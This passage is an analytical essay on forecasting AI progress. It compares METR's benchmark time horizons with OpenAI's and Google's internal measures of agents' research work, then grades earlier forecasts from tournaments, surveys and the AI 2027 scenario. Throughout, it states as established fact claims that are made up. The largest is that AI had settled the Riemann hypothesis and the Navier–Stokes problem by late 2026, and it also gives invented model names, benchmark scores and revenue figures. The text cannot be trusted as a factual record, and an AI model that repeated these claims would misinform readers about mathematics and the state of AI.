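A much stronger criticism came the day after METR's update. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters had to rely on benchmarks when nothing better existed, but that OpenAI and Google have now released data on how AI performs in their own research. He compares the two kinds of evidence in three steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and convert it into an 80% time horizon on METR's scale.
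2. Take the 80% time horizon for work that people inside the company gave to AI.
3. Divide the benchmark figure by the internal one.

He does the same for the *AI 2027* scenario and for an ECI-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models' horizon on 1 September.

| Benchmark or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, matched to the company's model | 33 | 41 |
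| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion, leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal adjusts the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes. By these estimates, AI inside these companies reliably finishes jobs that would take a person about a quarter of an hour, while the benchmarks suggest it can finish jobs that would take most of a working day.

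Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. He takes Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and says some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

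### What OpenAI measured

Naam's OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November. OpenAI grouped the assignments that its researchers gave to coding agents by how long each would take a person, then estimated the share that the agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups:

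| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four numbers are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. Treat the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fit METR's curve to each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
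| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon for October agrees with Faisal's adjusted figure. But the 50% horizon is about eight times longer, and it doubled roughly every five months, close to METR's pace. Someone looking only at the 80% horizon would conclude that OpenAI's agents had barely improved since March, although their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled.

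The two measures diverge because task length now affects success less. With each doubling of task length, the odds of success halved in March but fell by only 37% in October. When the curve is this flat, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires a much shorter task, and small changes in the data greatly change how short. If OpenAI's 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon in this calculation would be 24 minutes, and if it had been 37%, under ten minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

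OpenAI presumably knows how its agents do on shorter tasks, which would make its estimate firmer. But every internal horizon that Naam uses falls between two and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty in that range. If the same is true of OpenAI's work, a modest gain in reliability could raise the 80% horizon from ten minutes to 30 or more.

The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is some evidence against the idea that AI is good at whatever a computer can check, since code is easier to test than most things. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering.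 That may be too harsh, because OpenAI counts a task as a success only if no human intervened, so an agent that needed one correction presumably counts as a failure even if it saved a researcher most of a day.

The measure also explains how OpenAI could claim more in September, when it announced in an earlier report with the same main title that it had built an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can sometimes finish a task that long with human direction and still fail at most four-to-eight-hour tasks when nobody helps.

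### Whether the two horizons are comparable

Naam discusses three objections to his argument: the ECI may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and some of the tasks inside companies may be impossible.

The objection about Anthropic is the weakest. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare OpenAI's and Google's models with those companies' own internal results, so another company's lead can't explain them. The lead would also have to be about 18 months, since that is how long a 33-fold gain takes at a doubling every 3.6 months. METR did find that Anthropic's progress had sped up, though it could not publish most of the evidence. But in October, Hong and colleagues tested models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first.

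The objection about the ECI applies more strongly to some of Naam's figures than to others. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about three or four working weeks. METR's update puts recent models at about one working week. If both describe the same generation of models, the conversion is too high by a factor of about three or four, and so are the ratios of 133 and 177. The model-matched figures are consistent with METR's estimate, since they imply 80% horizons of six to nine hours and therefore 50% horizons of about 25 to 53 hours.

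Part of what Naam found therefore comes from a fault in extrapolating from the ECI, not in METR's measurements. This supports his advice to rely less on extrapolations, but it also means the gap between performance on tests and at real work is smaller than it appears from his most striking numbers.

Impossible tasks could matter a great deal. A benchmark's designers remove tasks that nobody can solve, while a researcher may ask for something that can't be done, leave out necessary information or change the plan halfway through. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours on tasks that are possible, and its odds of success halve when the length doubles. Adding some impossible tasks has this effect:

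| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed an 80% success rate. A human researcher would fail the impossible tasks too, so OpenAI would need to know how often people finish the same assignments without help to measure what AI lacks. But some of these failures fairly count against the agent, because a good colleague often notices that a request makes no sense and finds out what the person wanted.

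The human times differ as well. METR's human testers are more like new hires than people who know a project, so they take longer. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced team member, the same task counts as shorter in OpenAI's data than in METR's, which makes the gap look larger. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also warns that the choice of human comparison can shift the horizons.

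A fairer estimate of the gap compares 50% horizons, which are less sensitive to impossible tasks. METR's is a working week, or 40 hours, and OpenAI's data imply about 2.2 hours, a ratio of 18. Dividing by 2.3 to adjust for the difference between people leaves a ratio of about eight. These numbers are rough, and the remaining differences could move them either way, but measurement seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. The two horizons are both in hours but measure different things, and METR's is a poor guide to how long a job one can safely leave to an agent.

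### Success rates and usefulness

An agent with a short time horizon at 80% reliability can still be useful. Its usefulness depends on how much time a success saves the person delegating and how long that person takes to recognise a failure.

A researcher who delegates a three-hour task to an agent with October's 46% success rate saves 63 minutes on average, if checking the result takes 20 minutes and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand when the agent fails. At March's rate of 23%, delegating would have saved 21 minutes, so doubling the success rate triples the benefit. If checking takes an hour, delegating adds 19 minutes of work at March's rate and saves 23 minutes at October's.

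This is another reason verifiable work benefits first, since good automatic tests make checking easy. Lewis makes a related point that for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could transform the world, and further gains in reliability matter much less. An 80% threshold is a strange standard for work in which one success in ten would be a triumph, though it is appropriate where errors are serious and hard to notice.

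In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. People can easily misjudge a choice they will never have to make, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents are good only for 15-minute tasks.

### Code, releases and revenue

Usage figures are weaker evidence of productivity gains than they appear. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. This doesn't mean the researcher became 50 times as productive. The amount of output measures how much people use AI, and it would also rise if a model wrote longer answers.

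A better test is to follow the work from the first line of code to something a customer can use. Suppose a company does this and finds that AI has raised its coding activity by 180% but its software releases by only 30%.

That is what one would expect if coding is only part of making software. Let c be the share of the time between releases that goes on coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%) and nothing else changes, then:

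increase in the rate of releases = 1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

The result is 1.3 when c is about 36%. In this example, people spend the other 64% deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and fixing what they dislike. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. The calculation treats coding activity as coding speed, which overstates how much AI speeds up coding if some of the extra code is of little use.

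AI's coding ability could therefore be real despite such a result. But a forecaster can't infer a gain in the whole from a gain in one step without knowing what limits the other steps. The extra output would stay small while people did the other 64% of the work, but could rise quickly if AI learned to do that too. Much of that work requires judgement, which is where the models METR tested were weakest.

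The evidence from research is mixed. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined long-running records of progress in seven areas of algorithmic efficiency, including chess software, data compression and matrix multiplication. By August 2026 none showed a clear acceleration, though discovery of security vulnerabilities and new mathematics had sped up. A computer can, at least in principle, check or score results in all of these areas. If progress on verifiable tasks carried over automatically to verifiable research, progress in the seven areas should have sped up too. It may yet do so, since a record published in August can include only discoveries already made and reported.

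Revenue suggests that benchmark gains do carry over to real work. Epoch AI found that forecasters who predicted 2025 benchmark scores well expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers don't pay for test scores, so some of them must find the models useful or expect to. But people will pay for AI's help long before they can leave it unsupervised.

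### A delay or a divergence

Whether the gap between performance on tests and at work is growing matters more to a forecast than its size. If a model's horizon at work is always one thirty-second of its horizon on tests, the horizon at work follows the same exponential five doublings later. A constant gap delays the effects of AI without weakening the case for extrapolation. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark trend becomes a worse guide to real work every year.

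The table shows how long an 80% horizon of 15 minutes at work would take to reach eight hours, at METR's doubling time and at the two rates calculated from OpenAI's data.

| Doubling time of the horizon at work | Basis | Time to reach eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's benchmark trend | 1.5 years |
| 5 months | OpenAI's 50% horizon | about 2 years |
| 19 months | OpenAI's 80% horizon | about 8 years |

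Naam's conclusion depends on something like the bottom row. But the gap he found widened partly because of the forecasts he chose. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. On METR's trend, benchmark horizons would have grown 2.2- to 2.6-fold over the four or five months to October, so the gap could triple only if OpenAI's internal horizon had shrunk or the forecast line was steeper than METR's. Since Naam says the internal horizon grew, the forecast line must account for much of the change.

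Errors in METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are more likely to explain a constant gap than a widening one. ErnestScribbler found that these errors can change the time horizons a lot but change METR's doubling time by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length could explain a widening gap, for example if METR used more skilled people to time its harder tasks.

OpenAI cautions that the work people delegate may also have changed. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. Users who trust an agent more will give it vaguer and harder tasks, even among tasks of the same length. Its success rate can then stay the same while its abilities grow, as a surgeon who takes the hardest cases may have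 worse results than a colleague.

OpenAI's four success rates are even compatible with no widening. Suppose 30% of assignments of two to eight hours can't be finished without human help, whatever the agent's ability, and that on the rest the odds of success halve as the length doubles. If the agent's 50% horizon on the rest was 1.4 hours in March and 5.4 hours in October, the success rates would be 23% and 14% in March, and 46% and 34% in October. All four are within one percentage point of OpenAI's figures. That horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, the same as METR's.

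I chose the 30% because it fits, so this is no evidence that the share is right.

The same data can fit a gap that is growing quickly or one that isn't growing, depending on why the agents fail. Even the optimistic reading implies a limit. If 30% of assignments really do need a person, better agents will complete more of the other 70%, but people will remain necessary for the rest until AI can supply whatever they were contributing.

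Researchers can settle whether benchmark gains carry over to real work by giving successive models the same real tasks and judging the results as they would a colleague's. Hong and colleagues have begun to do this with work that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models earned an average of 65% of the points on the marking scheme, which is different from the share of jobs they finished to a usable standard. AI failed every task in an earlier test by their colleague Anson Ho, but that test used a smaller set of tasks, so the two results don't give a rate of progress. Testing next year's models on the new set would give one, and any change in the score could not be due to researchers delegating different work.

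## How forecasts made each way have turned out

Epoch AI's test will need another year, but many forecasts recorded between 2021 and early 2026 can already be checked. Most are about test scores, which forecasters usually underestimated. A smaller number are about money, jobs and public opinion, where forecasters have erred in both directions.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics. They forecast the best scores that AI would reach by June 2022 on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for strong high-school students.

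According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much larger. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened, so a higher number is better:

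| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups were surprised, and the superforecasters more so. But AI was only one of the tournament's subjects, and across all 38 questions that have come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

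The no-change rule's success is not a reason to expect AI to stop improving. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rule does well on both kinds of question, but it would have done very badly on MATH.

These forecasters greatly overestimated green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

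One of the tournament's AI forecasts for 2030 already looks very low. The experts and the superforecasters both thought that year's most expensive training run would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, though that paid for much more than one training run. For Planned Obsolescence, a reader looked through the tournament's records and found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters.

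### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 of them answered. They were an unusual group. Most had some experience in AI but no more than five years of it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
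|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
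| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

For a group that expected very fast progress, these are good forecasts of test scores. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average across the seven questions, 77% of the ranges did, with revenue the worst at 58%. But everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so this is a test with seven questions, not hundreds.

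The survey's combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because the errors of two groups of respondents roughly cancelled. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24% had already beaten the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement, a year ahead of time. Those who answered afterwards overreacted, and their median was around 10 points too high.

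Respondents made a different kind of error on revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, and the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Even tripling the three companies' true starting revenue of around $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked about the dangers of AI, using the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models. Respondents correctly thought the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would more likely than not rise from low to medium. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did.

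### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its members include more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Several of its forecasts were out of date almost at once:

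| Question | When asked | Experts' forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, end of 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| The same, end of 2030 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| First 80% time horizon of eight hours | Apr–May 2026 | 2030 | possibly reached in 2026 |
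| FrontierMath saturated by the end of 2030 | 2025 | 23% of experts expected it | 94% in September 2026 |

The programming result comes from only 15 problems, so it could easily have been lower. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of that size. The median expert had thought AI would need until 2030 to solve five.

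The panel's time-horizon forecast is the most striking case because it is so recent. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The panel had expected about that much progress by the end of December.

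METR's November update gave a 50% horizon of a working week, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours at METR's usual ratio between the two. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028, so AI may already have reached that mark. The comparison is only approximate because METR has changed its tasks since the survey.

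Forecasts of AI use have also been too low, but by a smaller margin. According to Todd, most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.

### Research mathematics

The largest error in the record concerns famous open problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median forecast was about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By the end of November 2026, less than two years after the survey, AI had settled two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the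 Riemann hypothesis.

AI systems also did well in October, when First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five of them ten problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven at a total cost of $36. Mathematicians who graded the answers still found much of the writing poor, and only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

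LEAP's members did only slightly better than the researchers of 2024. In 2025 the median expert gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who expected such results soon. When he said so in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

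The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, higher than most of the panel, and explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The historical record was discouraging, since the problems had been open for about a century on average and mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. He was influenced most by a remark from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Hassabis turned out to be roughly right about the date, although a different company solved one first.

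Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, and he will probably score well on that too. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and both proofs date from late 2026, so the official answer for 2027 will be no. The same low forecast will score equally well whether the forecaster thought AI was far from solving these problems or had read the rules.

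### Two forecasters who scored themselves

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already seemed much too low. The best model's time horizon had risen from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months, and ten months of the year remained.

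Cotra's reasoning shows how the error arose. At METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, a five-hour time horizon in November 2025 would grow to about 18 hours by the end of 2026. At the 109 days that METR had estimated for the period since 2024, it would grow to about 62 hours. She knew that the recent trend might be the right one, and raised her forecast from just under 20 hours to 24. Measured in doublings, that is only about a fifth of the way from the slower projection to the faster one.

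In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which now looks too high. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which would grow to a little over 50 hours by the end of December at the current doubling time. Her first forecast would then be too low by a factor of two and her second too high by about the same factor, although METR's new tasks make both comparisons rough.

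Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, checked his forecasts in October 2026. He had joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more optimistic about progress than most of its members, but still not optimistic enough on test scores:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
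| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | on track |
| Work tasks done with AI, 2027 | 12% | could still be on track |
| Leading companies' revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | may be too high |

He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecast halfway between that trend and the old one. He had also judged gains at low scores in percentage points rather than log-odds.

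Splitting the difference between two trends produces a number that neither predicts. The midpoint of Cotra's two trends is about 34 hours, which is almost double what the old trend predicts and a little over half of what the new one predicts. Someone who considers both equally likely would do better to publish a forecast with two peaks, near 18 and 62 hours, and then see which one the next model's result supports.

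### The *AI 2027* scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with dated predictions for company revenue, test scores, computing power and much else. The group now grades the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. If a milestone takes nine months when the scenario allowed six, real progress is 67% as fast as the scenario's.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at around $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation was behind, at $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. AI also sped up research less than predicted, partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025.

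The scenario's accuracy on time horizons depends on which graph is used. METR's results ran at 66% of the pace on the graph the group had published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

By August the AI Futures Project's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, which Todd cites as one of the best records of any forecast. Part of the rise, however, came because the group stopped grading older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the scenario's clear misses. The group considers a prediction about public attention to AI its biggest error. It also found no sign that China had merged its companies' AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

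Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The group's own forecasts for advanced AI got later during 2025. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

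### Forecasts that were too high

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much. The AI Digest respondents forecast 88% for the end of 2025, and the best score was 80.9%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of that year, when the best score was 74.5%. Epoch AI couldn't fully explain the shortfall. Faulty questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the test, and the models it tried had together solved 87% of the problems, so a higher score seemed possible.

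Public opinion moved much less than people in the field expected. The respondents predicted 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and some forecast more than 5% because they expected AI to disrupt the job market. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

Predictions about whole occupations have a worse record. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed this as a miss. AI was improving quickly at reading scans, but ten years later the profession has not become obsolete.

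Self-driving cars have progressed, but much later than forecast. Mitchell began her 2021 paper by recalling that they were supposed to arrive in 2020. In the last quarter of 2024, they provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. The median LEAP expert expects that share to be 7.3% in 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030, while superforecasters expect 8% in 2030.

Mayland doubled the share every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The experts' figure for 2027 requires the share to triple each year, so Mayland was more cautious than they were, even though he extended the trend. He explained that AI's abilities can build up while their use spreads slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one set of regulations after another.

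The ledger also counts three predictions for 2025 by heads of AI companies as misses: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, came true. Todd judges company leaders more favourably. He thinks that if you had expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months, you would have done well. The two judgements can be reconciled because the ledger collects the most prominent predictions and marks one that comes true a few months late the same as one that hasn't come true in ten years.

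Older surveys show a similar split between subjects. In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk later found that they had got the overall pace about right. But Planned Obsolescence notes that they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. In a second survey in mid-2022, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

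AI's game-playing has since caught up somewhat. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June, already falsifying a prediction for the year.

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus produced the same pattern with money at stake. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. People have mostly underestimated test scores and, recently, revenue, so it is too broad to say that they underestimate AI.

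### Sorting the forecasts by method

Few forecasters explain their numbers, and those who do usually combine several arguments. Only a few dozen AI Digest respondents wrote anything. Still, some forecasts rest mainly on one way of reasoning:

| Forecast | Main argument | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low answers on Cybench | The tasks are very hard | Present abilities | Too low |
| Low answers on OSWorld | Models are poor at handling images | Present abilities | Too low |
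| High answers on SWE-bench Verified | Scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve | Rate of progress | Too high |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Revenue doubles or triples each year | Rate of progress | Too low |
| Cotra's January forecast | Time horizons double a little less than twice a year | Rate of progress | Too low |
| FrontierMath in 2025, by the writer of Epoch AI's review | Three quarters of the problems are at graduate level or below | Task difficulty | Too high |

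Both arguments from present abilities led to forecasts that were too low. On OSWorld, models were indeed weak with images, but this mattered less than people thought because models could do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. When such arguments fail, it is often because the task doesn't require the ability that the forecaster correctly says AI lacks.

Forecasts based on the rate of progress have been too high in some cases and too low in others. This is a better record than that of forecasts based on present abilities, but it also shows how much the method leaves to the forecaster's judgment. Cotra and Todd both trusted trends, yet their forecasts were too low on several questions because they had to choose between an old trend and a new one. Extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament partly because mechanically extending a line doesn't require that choice.

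Epoch AI's review based its estimate on the difficulty of the FrontierMath problems. About a quarter were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that mastered both groups would score around 75%. The levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer without a full argument. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, but it passed 75% within another nine months, so the estimate was wrong about the date by less than a year, while most of LEAP's experts were wrong by at least four years.

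In an article of March 2025, Todd based his forecast of AI progress on four inputs: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time per question, and better software around the model. He argued that all four would keep driving progress until 2028, and so far they have. But he could not infer from them how fast progress would be, and he now considers about half of his figures for the end of 2026 too slow.

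These cases can't show which method is best. Forecasters chose their own methods, those who wrote down their reasons may not be typical, and almost every forecast covers a period in which AI progress sped up. A method that tends to produce high forecasts will look good in such a period even if its reasoning is unsound.

### How many surprises there were

Many of the forecasts that were too low missed for the same reason, so a long list of them is weaker evidence that people underestimate AI than it seems. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and long software tasks at once. A forecaster who didn't expect them would have been too low on the mathematical olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons because of that single mistake.

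In 2023, Jessica Taylor predicted that AI would still fail at a type of word puzzle in 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked the prediction as false and attributed her underestimate especially to reasoning models.

In the 2022 tournament, experts had given each of the four AI results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But if all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, the combined evidence is only about as strong as that from a single ratio.

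At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have projected the FrontierMath score to September 2026 by extending a straight line in log-odds. Starting the line from o3's 18.7%, on Epoch AI's own test in December 2024, would have given 61%. Starting it a month earlier, when the score was 2%, would have given about 88%, much closer to the actual 94%. The earlier start treats the arrival of reasoning models as an ordinary part of the trend, and so in effect assumes that something comparable will happen again.

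Not every miss has this cause, because the models that beat the forecasts for MATH and MMLU in June 2022 came out more than two years before the first reasoning model. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic, which began in October 2025, may be a third surprise. If progress were as likely to beat expectations as to fall short, three surprises in a row would all be on the fast side one time in eight. That is a reason to raise forecasts, but a much weaker one than dozens of separate misses would be.

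### Questions that are easy to settle

Forecasting surveys need questions with clear answers, so they lean towards verifiable tasks, as benchmarks do, and AI probably improves fastest on those tasks. Forecasters could therefore look too cautious on a typical survey even if they were right about the rest of the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none.

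People can disagree about how a forecast turned out even when the answer is a number. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which almost nobody had thought possible a year earlier. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that on one leading test the systems receive the market's price as part of the question, and that none of them reliably improves on it. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals finished slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

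Broader questions are harder still. In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know how likely "rapid" progress was by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human programmer. Opinions can't be scored, so it asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute at first reported as the chance of rapid progress.

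titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are different things. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The right answer to LEAP's question is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. The institute corrected its wording, but nobody knows which question the respondents had in mind.

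### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

So far, people who forecast test scores well don't agree about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the questions that had come due and their estimate of the risk from AI or any other threat by 2100. If the accurate forecasters did agree, their views would deserve extra weight.

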